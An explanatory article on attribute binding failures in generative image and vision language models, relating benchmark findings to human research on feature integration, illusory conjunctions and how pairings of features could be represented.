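# Attribute binding failures in generative models and what they show about following compositional specifications

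## What an attribute binding failure is

An attribute binding failure happens when a generative model produces the requested properties but attaches them to the wrong things. Researchers have studied it mostly in text-to-image models, which turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture, but it also occurs in models that answer questions about pictures and models that handle only text. The things a prompt names are its entities, and the properties it gives them, such as a colour, a material or a shape, are their attributes. Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity.

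Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", a model can swap the colours and produce a blue apple and a red cup. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo, which models of the time could turn into a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. In leakage, an attribute spreads to something else without a swap, so the apple is red but so is the cup or the tablecloth. Rassin and colleagues found pink on the chair when they asked for "a pink clock and a brown chair", and spikes on an unrequested plant when they asked for "a spiky bowl and a green cat".

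The model can also make an omission, leaving out the cup or drawing it with no blue. For "a frog and a brown apple", two of the systems in the same study put no brown in the image. If the prompt includes a relation, such as "a red apple to the left of a blue cup", the model can draw both objects correctly and still put the apple on the right.

Models also have learned expectations, which are pairings so common in training data that they can override the request. Carrots are usually orange, so a prompt for a purple carrot may still produce an orange one. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines this with an image generator turned into a classifier, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. When objects had their natural colours, the model relied on a shortcut from the word "carrot" to the colour orange. When the colours were swapped, the shortcut stopped working, and the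 mismatch the model detected moved onto the carrot itself.

### The definition

An output contains a binding error if the request gives attribute A to entity X but not to entity Y, and A appears on Y. Swaps and leakage both meet this condition. When an attribute leaks into the scenery, Y is the background.

In an attribute binding failure, an attribute can appear on a wrong object and still appear on the right one. Rassin and colleagues had human raters check images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022. On one set of simple prompts, the raters found 59% of attributes on the right object and 69% on a wrong one. These add up to more than 100%, so over a quarter of the attributes must have appeared on both.

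Omissions fall outside this definition because no attribute ends up on the wrong entity. A green cup does too, if the prompt never mentioned green. A reversed relation is a similar failure, but it mixes up which entity plays which part, and *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) lists "role binding" as a separate type from attribute binding. Marioriyad, Soleymani Baghshah and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive*, use a broader definition. They sort failures into missing entities, incorrect attribute binding, wrong spatial relations and wrong counts, and their attribute category covers any case where an entity lacks its specified attribute, which would include the green cup.

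The definition concerns outputs rather than their causes, so an error caused by a learned expectation may or may not count as a binding failure. If the prompt is "a purple carrot and a green cup", an orange carrot is simply the wrong colour. If the prompt is "a purple carrot and an orange cup", an orange carrot meets the definition, though a single picture can't show whether the orange came from the cup or from the model's expectation that carrots are orange. Rassin and colleagues report a case with this problem. Their prompt describes a blue and white dog in front of a black door, and the models drew a black and white dog. The researchers put this down to the usual colours of dogs, but the black could equally have leaked from the door.

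Finer divisions are possible. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, study pictures of several people, where the user supplies a reference photo of each person and the model has to combine them. They compare every person in the generated picture with every person in a real target picture, and name four patterns:

- swap: each generated person matches at most one real person, and at least one match is wrong
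- dominance: everyone in the generated picture matches the same real person
- blending: one generated person matches two or more real people
- drift: a generated person no longer matches the right original, and doesn't match anyone else either

Dominance and blending are both forms of leakage. Drift is not a binding error, and the distinction matters when comparing models. On faces, the image model Seedream 4.5 confused 36.1% of people with somebody else, while only 5.3% drifted. HunyuanImage-3.0 confused 15.6%, and 45.6% drifted. Both models got many faces wrong, but only Seedream's errors were mainly binding errors.

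### The smallest test

A binding error needs a second entity because the attribute needs somewhere wrong to go. If the whole prompt is "a red apple" and the apple comes out green, the model got a colour wrong and there is no more to say. (A lone red apple in front of a wall that has also turned red is a borderline case. There is a second thing in the picture, but the model supplied it.)

A prompt with two entities tests binding only if their attributes differ, because exchanging the colours in "a red apple and a red cup" changes nothing. Ideally, each attribute should also be plausible on both objects. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image generators, gives the minimal case in a footnote: a model should be able to draw both "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat".

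These prompts contain the same words and differ only in which colour goes with which animal. Researchers call a list of a prompt's concepts without their pairings a bag of words. A model that keeps only this list would produce the same mix of pictures for both prompts. No picture of one dog and one cat can be right for both, so if the model succeeds on the first prompt 70% of the time, it can succeed on the second at most 30% of the time. Its average over the pair can't exceed 50%, and a model that reliably scores higher must be using information about the pairing.

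A single prompt offers no such guarantee, because a model that always drew brown dogs and black cats would score perfectly on half of the pair. Test sets therefore often include reversed prompts. Rassin and colleagues sampled prompts from a collection of about 3,200 captions and their swapped counterparts. One caption has a white bench and a green bush, and its counterpart has a green bench and a white bush. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that the standard models it tested did well on the most expected pairing and poorly when the attributes were swapped.

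### How a prompt becomes a picture

The first component is the text encoder, a network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Two common encoders are CLIP and T5. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to place the image and caption in each pair close together in a shared space. Google's T5 was trained to treat every language task as turning input text into output text, and it handles syntax better than CLIP. *oboro* (2025), a report on a small image model, describes the usual combination as CLIP supplying what to draw and T5 how to draw it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used only CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use both. Some newer systems use neither. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, encodes prompts with Qwen3-VL, a large model trained on both text and images (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical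 Report*, 2026).

Researchers suspected early on that the encoder was at fault. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper, reports that the model has trouble with two cubes of different colours, and suggests that CLIP's vector for a whole image may not tie attributes to objects. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) lends this some support: CLIP could recognise attributes in synthetic scenes but did no better than chance at matching them to objects. However, Stable Diffusion sometimes matched them correctly even though it uses a CLIP encoder for its prompts, so the encoder can't lose the pairing entirely.

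Encoders also mix information from neighbouring words. This is usually the reason to use one, but it causes an error in "a green bag and a red apple". *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows that the vector for "red" contained some of the earlier "green", which produced a solid green region in the image.

Most image generators then work by diffusion, which means starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. During training the network sees real images with noise mixed in. In the recipe that Khan, Chen and Song (2026), in *Draw and Tell*, describe, the mixture is

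xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + sε

where x₀ is the image, ε is the noise and s runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from image to noise. To make a new picture it starts at s = 1, where there is only noise, and moves backwards to s = 0 (in 28 steps, in their case), using the prompt at every step. The recipe goes by the name of rectified flow and is a close relative of the original diffusion method. The network generally works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels at the end.

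Words influence the picture through attention. The network computes a query vector for each patch of the unfinished image and a key vector for each token of the prompt. The better a query matches a key, the more of that token's content is added to that patch. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q contains the queries, K contains the keys and d is the length of each vector. The weights for each word form a map of where it influences the picture. The map for "red" should ideally cover only the apple. If it also covers the cup, the cup is liable to turn red.

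In cross-attention, the older arrangement, information flows only from text to image. Joint attention puts the text tokens and image patches into a single sequence in which each can draw on all the others. The text vectors then change as the image forms, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that they come to hold information about the image's current state. Most leading diffusion models now use joint attention, according to *TIDE* (2026).

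Other generators do not use diffusion. They convert images into sequences of discrete tokens and predict them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats these autoregressive models and the diffusion transformers as the two main lines of development. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds hybrids in which an autoregressive model plans the picture and a diffusion model renders it. Autoregressive models also misplace attributes. When Marioriyad and colleagues compared models in 2024, the autoregressive LlamaGen scored 0.27 to 0.29 on colour binding, below the 0.38 of the similarly sized Stable Diffusion 1.4.

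Vision language models work in the opposite direction, taking an image and a question and answering in text. Many benchmarks use them to grade generated pictures, but they make binding errors too. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) showed models photographs of several objects of the same kind and asked questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" It adapts the definition above to reading images, counting an answer as a binding error if it is wrong for the car in question but correct for another car in the group. A colour that no car in the group has counts as a hallucination. Five open models made binding errors on 19.8% of questions on average, and two commercial ones on 7.6%.

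### From pairs to specifications

A specification is the full set of requirements that a request places on the output. It is compositional when the requirements refer to one another, so a picture can contain every item mentioned and still be wrong. Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *CoBind* by writing prompts as graphs. The graph for "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere on a wooden table" has a node for each of the three entities and three attributes, a line from each attribute to the entity it describes, and more lines for the spatial relations. Swapping the two colors changes two of the lines but none of the nodes.

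Kamath and colleagues divide a prompt's requirements into atoms, each of which is one object, attribute, count or relation. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms. An image satisfies the prompt only if it gets every atom right.

A cup wrongly drawn red might come from a general weakness in meeting linked requirements, in which case longer requests should fail for the same reason. Or it might come from one faulty step, such as an encoder that spreads "red" across the sentence, and be little guide to how the model handles counts, relations or anything else. Success with colour may not carry over to other attributes either. In *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), people judged five open image models, and the four from 2024 passed 93 to 97% of colour-binding prompts (the older Stable Diffusion XL passed 40%). The same four passed only 30 to 60% of the prompts about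 shape and 37 to 63% of those about texture. Some of the shape failures may not be binding errors, because the models may be unable to draw those shapes on any object.

As of late 2026, two-object colour prompts are nearly solved, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes scores on the older benchmarks as increasingly saturated. Models still often fail on prompts with many linked requirements. In the human evaluation by Kamath and colleagues, the best model got every atom right on only 35.8% of prompts. In October 2026 the best image model on *GenOlympiad* (2026), Google's Nano Banana Pro, had a strict score of 23.9, though that benchmark also tests physics and text rendering.

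## How people keep features attached to objects

People who look at a red rose in a grey vase almost never see a grey rose in a red vase. This is hard to explain because the brain handles colour, shape and motion in partly separate systems. Brain damage can take away only a person's colour vision, or only their perception of motion. *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* cites such patients as convincing evidence that the systems are at least partly independent. If one system registers red and grey while another registers a rose and a vase, something has to record which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

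Suppose a brain, or a network, represents a scene by adding together the codes for everything in it. A red apple and a blue cup give

red + apple + blue + cup

and a blue apple and a red cup give

blue + apple + red + cup

If a scene is represented by adding the numbers that stand for its features, two scenes with the same features paired differently have the same total, because order makes no difference to a sum. Like a bag of words, the total doesn't record the pairing. Choosing different numbers or using longer or more precise codes doesn't help, because the addition loses that information.

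### Feature integration theory

The psychologists Treisman and Gelade give the best-known account of how people keep features attached to objects in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). They divide perception into two stages. In the first, the visual system registers simple features such as "red" or "vertical" across the whole scene at once, without attention. In the second, attention moves from place to place and joins the features at each place into an object. Treisman and Gelade call attention the "glue" that holds the features together.

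Treisman explains the mechanism in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. The brain has separate maps for colours, orientations and directions of motion, and a master map of locations connects them. Attending to one spot on the master map retrieves the features the other maps hold for that spot, such as red and horizontal. When attention spreads over the whole scene, a person can tell which features are present but not how they go together.

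If this is right, people should be quick to find a single feature in a crowd and slow to find a combination of features. Treisman and Gelade asked six people to look for a green T on cards that also held brown Ts and green Xs. Every other letter shared either its colour or its shape with the target, so only the combination identified it. The same people also looked for a target with a unique colour or shape, either a blue letter or an S. The cards held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters.

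Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the time people took to find the green T, but only 3.1 milliseconds to the time for the blue letter or the S. When there was no green T on the card, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds, a little over twice as much. This is roughly what we would expect if people check letters one by one and stop at the target, which they would find halfway through on average. On cards with a single letter, the green T took no longer to find than the other targets.

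Treisman and Gelade tested whether the green T was hard to find only because it looked a bit like everything around it. They had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This was slower overall than looking for the green T, but the times didn't rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses, so people probably weren't checking them one at a time.

The theory also predicts that people can know what they saw without knowing where it was. Treisman and Gelade briefly showed people a grid of red Os and blue Xs with one target that differed from the rest, either an orange letter or an H. When people placed the target more than one square away from its true position, they still identified it correctly 68% of the time in one experiment and 75% in another, where guessing would give 50%. When the target was a combination of colour and shape, the figures were 50% and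 45%, so people who misplaced it did about as well as guessing.

The search times have other explanations. Pashler (1987) proposed that people search a display clump by clump, checking everything within a clump at once. Treisman later found that people could locate some combinations, such as colour and size, very quickly if the features were distinct enough. She suggested that people can reject a whole set of items by one feature, for example everything moving left and right, and then look for green among the rest. This would let them find a combination without joining the features of each item. Slow search is therefore only indirect evidence about binding, and a better test is whether people put features together wrongly.

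### Illusory conjunctions

If attention joins features, people who can't focus their attention should sometimes join features incorrectly. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, looked for these errors, which they called illusory conjunctions.

Their display, shown for about 200 milliseconds, had three coloured letters in a row with a black digit at each end. Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, gives the example of the letters T, N and X in pink, green and brown. People had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention across the row, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. According to Treisman, they gave a letter another letter's colour on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they got a combination right.

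Some of these could be lucky guesses, or unlucky ones. A person who saw the N and missed its colour might say "red" and happen to name a colour that was in the display. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes how Treisman and Schmidt controlled for this. They told people to look for a particular target, such as a red N, and used three kinds of display:

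- a red N, a green X and a blue S, where the target is present. People said yes 68% of the time.
- a green N, a red X and a blue S, where the target is absent but someone could make it by moving the red from the X to the N. People said yes 35% of the time.
- a green N, a brown X and a blue S, where there is no red to move. People said yes 22% of the time.

Guesses and misread colours can produce the 22%. The other 13 percentage points appeared only when the display contained the parts of a red N.

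However, people might have been checking for each feature separately. The display with the red X contains both "red" and "N", so someone who says yes whenever both are present would give false alarms without ever seeing a red N. Treisman and Schmidt therefore ran a different task, in which people saw five coloured letters and judged whether any two were identical in both shape and colour. The number of ways to create a false match by moving a colour between letters predicted people's errors, even after accounting for the total number of matching features.

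Later researchers put the correction for guessing into a formula. In Henderson and McClelland's experiments (*Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, 2020), each display had two letters in different colours, chosen from four possible colours. Someone guessing at random would name the right colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half of the time. Pure guessing should therefore produce half as many wrong pairings, where someone names the other letter's colour, as absent colours. Any wrong pairings beyond that number count as illusory conjunctions.

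The features in these errors seem to move quite freely. Treisman reports that people were as likely to see a large triangle filled with the blue of a small outlined circle as with the blue of another large triangle. Parts of shapes can also recombine. People looking for a dollar sign often reported one when the display contained only Ss and diagonal lines, and just as often when the lines were the sides of triangles. Expectations limit the errors, though. Treisman and Gelade point out that people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, even when their attention is elsewhere. Similar learned expectations can make an image model produce an orange carrot when asked for a purple one, but they mostly help human vision because most carrots people see are orange.

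### Balint's syndrome

Balint's syndrome is a rare condition that follows damage to both parietal lobes, which process where things are. Patients tend to see only one object at a time. The best-known patient, R.M., had two strokes in his fifties. When researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X, according to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. He also complained that colours kept shifting or floated off to one side. He made such errors on 23% of trials even when he had as long as ten seconds to look, so lack of time can't explain them.

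Motion can also be attached to the wrong object. In *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions*, R.M. watched two letters moving in different ways and often reported the shape of one with the motion of the other. *Seeing without a Scene* describes another patient, who looked at an opaque yellow water pitcher and said it looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She identified the shape and colour correctly but attributed the yellow to a liquid that wasn't there.

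Patients with damage on one side of the brain allow a clearer comparison, because their healthy side can serve as the control. Cohen and Rafal (1991), in *Attention and Feature Integration*, tested a woman with a lesion in one parietal lobe. While a digit task held her attention in the middle of the display, she made far more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the lesion than on the other. Without that task, errors on the affected side fell sharply. This is good evidence that attention matters, although it comes from one person. R.M.'s case doesn't isolate attention as well, because his strokes damaged his sense of where things were. He may have miscombined features because he had lost their locations, whether or not he could focus his attention.

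### Doubts about the role of attention

In *Illusory conjunctions*, Navon and Ehrlich (1995) argued that the 1982 experiments had not isolated attention. People who did the digit task also saw the display for a different length of time, knew less about where to look and waited longer before reporting the letters. When Navon and Ehrlich removed these differences, people still combined features wrongly more often than they reported features that weren't there, but they did so to the same extent with or without the extra task. They think the gap between the two kinds of error follows from how researchers define them, and they attribute much of people's performance to what happens after perception, such as remembering and reporting.

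Many illusory conjunctions may also have a simpler cause: crowding, which makes objects that are close together at the edge of vision hard to tell apart. Henderson and McClelland argue that crowding accounts for most of the illusory conjunctions in the literature, which occurred between neighbouring objects. In one earlier experiment they discuss, people made such errors even when the display stayed on for 15 seconds and they had no other task. Crowding can't explain Treisman and Schmidt's results, because their letters were too far apart.

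Henderson and McClelland therefore concentrated on errors between distant letters, which were so difficult to produce that several of their early attempts failed. The errors they did get depended mainly on whether the target letter was just inside one of the digits, on the side nearer the centre of the screen. The position of the letter that supplied the wrong colour made little difference. They suggest that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre, which weakens perception of any letter there and lets in colour from elsewhere. Attention would then still have a role in the errors, but a different one from joining features together.

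They also tested whether people forgot the pairing while reporting the digits. When people always reported the letter first, the errors disappeared, which seems to favour forgetting as the explanation. But people who know they'll report the letter first may also pay it more attention. In a further experiment, people found out the order only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them, so forgetting can't be the only cause.

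Two other results suggest that features don't recombine as freely as the theory implies. Prinzmetal showed people rows of circles containing a vertical line and a horizontal line and asked whether they saw a plus sign. The lines were always the same distance apart, but sometimes they were in the same row and sometimes in different rows. People reported a plus that wasn't there on 22% of trials when the lines shared a row and on 15% when they didn't, so the visual system must have already grouped the circles into rows by the time the lines combined. Hann reasoned that if two lines merge into an illusory plus, people should count one item too few. They didn't, and they were less confident about illusory pluses than about real ones.

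People clearly miscombine features more often than guessing would predict. It is much less certain that they do so because attention failed to join features that had no location.

### Ways to record a pairing

Feature integration theory describes when people pair features correctly, but not how a brain or a network could store a red apple and a blue cup differently from a blue apple and a red cup. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the codes within each pair, such as the code for red and the code for apple, and then adding the products.

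Let red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and let apple = (1, 0) and cup = (0, 1). Red and apple can share a code because colours and objects have different jobs in what follows. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the colour code by every number in the object code and puts the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the colour code and a column for each number in the object code. With a semicolon between rows, the correct scene is

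red ⊗ apple + blue ⊗ cup = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

and the swapped scene is

blue ⊗ apple + red ⊗ cup = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The first result is the identity matrix, with ones on the main diagonal. The second has ones on the other diagonal, so the two scenes now have different representations. Multiplying each matrix by the code for apple recovers the apple's color. The first gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue.

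This works perfectly only if the object codes don't overlap. If the code for cup were (0.6, 0.8), asking for the apple's colour in the correct scene would give (1, 0.6), which is red with some of the cup's blue mixed in. The grids also grow quickly. Binding two codes of 1,000 numbers each takes a grid of a million numbers, and adding a third code of the same length takes a billion. Related schemes, such as Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, compress the product back to the length of the original codes. This adds noise, which increases with every pair the system stores, so the system has to compare each answer with a list of known codes to find the closest match.

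An older idea is that the brain has a dedicated unit for each combination of features, such as a neuron that responds only to red apples. This would require many units. For ten colours and ten shapes, the brain needs 20 units if it codes them separately and 100 if it has one for every pair. For five properties with ten values each, the numbers are 50 and 100,000, and covering 1,000 positions in the visual field would raise the second number to 100 million. The brain would also need units for combinations that nobody has seen before.

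Treisman notes that many neurons do respond to combinations of features, such as motion with orientation. But people don't seem to develop new detectors for such combinations easily. In the search for the green T, Treisman and Gelade had two volunteers continue for 1,664 trials to see if they would develop a "green T" detector. The volunteers got somewhat faster, but each extra letter still slowed them down.

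Neurons could also use timing to mark a pairing. The cells for red and apple would fire together, and the cells for blue and cup would fire together at a slightly different moment. Peter Milner suggested a version of this in 1974, and Christoph von der Malsburg developed it. The scheme needs no extra units, but only a few objects can fit into each cycle before their signals overlap. Repeated features are also a problem. If the scene has a red apple, a red cup and a blue cup, the cells for red should fire with those for both apple and cup, and the cells for cup should fire with those for both red and blue, so all four groups end up firing together. The neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon doubt that the brain binds features this way, because such precise synchrony is rare in the cortex and there is no evidence that neurons can decode it.

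Serial attention avoids these problems by dealing with one object at a time, so there is never more than one colour to assign. However, this is slow. According to the line that Treisman and Gelade fitted to their data, people needed about 2.4 seconds to be sure that a card of 30 letters had no green T. Something must also keep the pairing after attention moves on.

Daniel Kahneman and Treisman proposed that the brain opens an object file for this purpose, a temporary record of each object's place and properties. Object files help when there are two objects of the same kind, unlike in the tensor example, which had only one apple. If there is a big red apple and a small blue apple, attaching each property to "apple" doesn't record which size goes with which colour. A separate file for each apple does. People seem able to maintain only a few files at once, usually around four. The idea also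 doesn't explain how a property gets into a file, though a tensor product could do it, with a code for "file 1" or "file 2" in place of the code for apple.

### One binding problem or several

Some critics think that vision never had the binding problem in this form. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that colour signals in the visual cortex are tied to a place in the visual field from the start, so the brain never has to assign a colour that has no location. If red and apple are both labelled "left", and blue and cup are both labelled "right", matching the labels is enough to pair them correctly. Treisman and Gelade found that people can identify a feature without locating it, which counts against the strongest version of this argument, but a coarse location label could be compatible with both the finding and the argument.

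The cognitive scientist Jerome Feldman distinguishes four questions that the word "binding" covers: how the brain coordinates its activity in general, why experience feels unified, how vision combines features, and how thought and language attach a value to a variable. A reader needs this last kind of binding to understand from "Mary pushed John" that Mary did the pushing.

Text-to-image models face both of the last two problems. A model can keep red on the apple by putting it in the apple's part of the image. A prompt has no such locations, so only grammar and word order connect "red" with "apple" in "a red apple and a blue cup." A text encoder therefore has to solve a problem closer to the one with Mary and John.

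## Why objects that share features get confused

A conjunctive representation has a separate code for every combination of features, such as "red apple". A compositional representation reuses the same parts, so it has one code for red that works for apples, cups and everything else. This requires fewer units. It also helps a system generalise, because what it learns about red things applies straight away to a red object it has never seen.

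Reusing the same few codes becomes a problem when there are several objects. If a red apple, a red cup and a blue cup all use them at once, the codes can mix and corrupt one another. Researchers call this interference. Frankland, Webb and Cohen use it in *Curse of Compositionality* to explain why people can count only a few things at a glance. In their account, the way the human mind generalises efficiently also limits how much it can process at once.

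People can avoid interference by attending to one object at a time. Vision language models have no obvious way to do this. According to *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, they process all the patches of an image in parallel, with no step that picks out one location.

### Search and counting

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) applied this account to AI models in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, and later work built on their tests. They tested four leading vision language models of the time (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, and Google's Parti and Muse).

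The first test was a visual search much like the one with the green T. Each picture had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also had a target. In the easy version, the distractors were red circles and the task was to detect whether anything was green. In the hard version, the distractors were red Ls and green Ts and the task was to detect a green L, which differed from them only in its combination of colour and shape.

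All four models were right every time in the easy version, however many distractors there were. In the hard version they were right about 90% of the time with 5 objects, and their accuracy fell sharply as the number grew. The same thing happened with 3D scenes of spheres and cubes. Both versions covered the same range of object counts, so the number of objects alone can't explain the errors. The prompts also told the models to describe each shape before answering, but this wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

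In the second test the models counted up to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for 1 to 5 objects and dropped sharply from 6, which is close to the limit for people who have no time to count one by one. The image generators had a similar limit when Campbell and colleagues asked them for 1 to 10 of an animal or food and had people count the objects in the images.

The vision language models counted most accurately when every object had its own colour and its own shape, and least accurately when all the objects were identical. Interference predicts this order, because identical objects share all their codes. But identical objects have no differing attributes to swap, so miscounting them can't be a binding error in the narrow sense. The models must be failing at the more basic task of keeping the objects separate.

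### Feature triplets

In the third test, the vision language models had to list every object in a scene with its colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. In their example, a green X and a green triangle share a colour, and the green triangle and a yellow triangle share a shape.

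In a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model that loses track of which colour goes with which shape can report a yellow X, which isn't there. The green triangle links the X to yellow because it shares its colour with the X and its shape with the yellow triangle.

The scenes had 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. In both kinds of scene, the models made more errors when there were more triplets or more objects. When the prompts described scenes of everyday objects, people checked the pictures and found that the image generators also made more errors with more triplets.

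This is the study's most direct evidence for interference, but it has some weaknesses. The error score was an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's description into the correct one, so it also rises when the model leaves out an object. Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene used, so scenes with many triplets were also more repetitive. A triplet also doesn't always make a false combination possible. Adding a yellow X to the example raises the count from one triplet to four, but a yellow X is then no longer a false combination.

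Objects that share a feature most likely cause extra errors because they have similar codes, so looking for one also brings up the other. The number of ways to pair the features can't explain these errors. If a model just added up the codes for all the features, three objects with three different colours and three different shapes would have six pairings with the same total. The triplet of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle would have only two, the true scene and one with a yellow X and two green triangles. By this measure the triplet should be easier.

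### Splitting the picture

If the trouble comes from having many objects in one picture, showing them separately should help. Campbell and colleagues tested this with visual analogies. They gave models a source pair of objects and two target pairs, and asked them to choose the target pair with the same relations as the source, for example the same shape but different colours. In one condition all three pairs were in a single picture, and in the other each pair had its own. They also asked the models to name the relations within pairs and list the features of every object. The table gives the models' accuracy with one picture and with three.

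| Model | Choosing the matching pair | Naming the relations | Listing all the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% → 99% | 80% → 91% | 85% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% → 60% | 84% → 89% | 100% → 100% |

GPT-4V gained the most from splitting the picture. It could solve nearly all the analogies once it read the objects correctly, so its original errors probably had more to do with seeing than with reasoning. Gemini listed every feature correctly from the single picture but chose the right pair only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so something other than binding must have held it back. Splitting the picture may also have helped because the model could see each object in more detail.

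### From binding errors to compositional representations

People often take binding errors as a sign that a model can't handle composition. Campbell and colleagues argue, surprisingly, that the errors are evidence of compositional representations. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model's codes for objects are either conjunctive or compositional.
2. If they were conjunctive, objects wouldn't interfere with one another, and there would be no binding errors.
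3. Models make binding errors.
4. So their codes are compositional.

The third premise is true. The search and counting results wouldn't establish it on their own, but in the *InstaBind-Lite* tests, models gave one car the colour of another.

The second premise is weaker. A model with a separate code for every combination of features could recognise a green T and a red L perfectly and still report them in the wrong places. It could also misread a small shape as one that happened to be elsewhere in the scene. But such misreadings shouldn't depend on which features the other objects share, and the errors in the triplet test apparently did.

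A code can reuse parts and still record how they are paired, so the first premise is too simple. Smolensky's tensor products do this. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors. They made pictures of 18 objects and trained probes (small classifiers) to identify, from a single summary vector, which of 64 combinations of colour and shape were present. A probe that used only weighted sums of the vector's numbers recovered 14% of this information, while one that also multiplied pairs of numbers recovered 45%. When they built the second probe from reusable parts, with one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, it still recovered about 39%. Much of the pairing information therefore had the form of a product of colour and shape, which is both conjunctive and compositional.

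Their results also suggest that objects interfere with one another most when the network has to compress a whole scene into one vector. No probe recovered more than 49% of the information from the summary vector, but a probe that could use the separate vectors for each patch of the image recovered 92%.

The conclusion of the argument can be checked directly, without going through the errors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, showed the open model Qwen2.5-VL pictures of one object at a time and compared its vectors for 16 combinations of colour and shape. If the codes were conjunctive, a red T should be no more similar to a red L than to a blue H. If they were compositional, the red T and the red L should be fairly similar. The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive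 one. (In both patterns every combination is identical to itself, so some correlation with the losing pattern is inevitable.)

When the same model searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. This is consistent with similar codes causing the confusion, but a sensible search for a green T would check green objects and Ts anyway.

So the conclusion is probably right for this model, but the measurements of its vectors support it better than its errors do. The conclusion is also modest, because a model that uses the same code for red everywhere has the parts it needs for composition but can still fail to assign red to the right object.

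### Other explanations

A weakness of the search test is that the easy version needed only colour, while the hard version also needed shape. A T and an L are harder to tell apart than red and green, so the models may just have had trouble recognising the letters.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models the same pictures of 4 to 256 objects and asked whether there was a plain yellow square (or a cube, in 3D). The models made errors less than 5% of the time when colour alone marked the target, and were also highly accurate when shape alone did. When only the combination of colour and shape marked it, their error rates reached 40 to 50% in large, varied displays. Since the models could tell the shapes apart, poor resolution can't be the main cause.

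However, searching for a single feature isn't always easy. When the distractors were textured yellow squares, the models missed the plain square about half the time in the largest displays. Some apparent binding failures may therefore be ordinary difficulty in telling objects apart.

Two of the combination searches help separate the effect of triplets from that of simple similarity. In the first, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, so each shared a feature with the target, a yellow square. In the second, about a third of the distractors were blue circles, which share no features with the target. People found the second search easier, probably because they could ignore everything blue. The models did worse on it and tended to answer that a yellow square was there. Zhang and colleagues think the models can't filter a display the way people do. Triplets are another possible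 reason, because a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form one, and recombining their features can produce a yellow square. But the models also reported many false yellow squares in the first search, which had no such triplets, so triplets can't be the only cause.

In the hardest 3D search, the models missed up to 79% of the targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there. If the models were assigning features to the wrong objects, they should also have reported some false targets. They may instead have defaulted to "no" when the picture was complicated.

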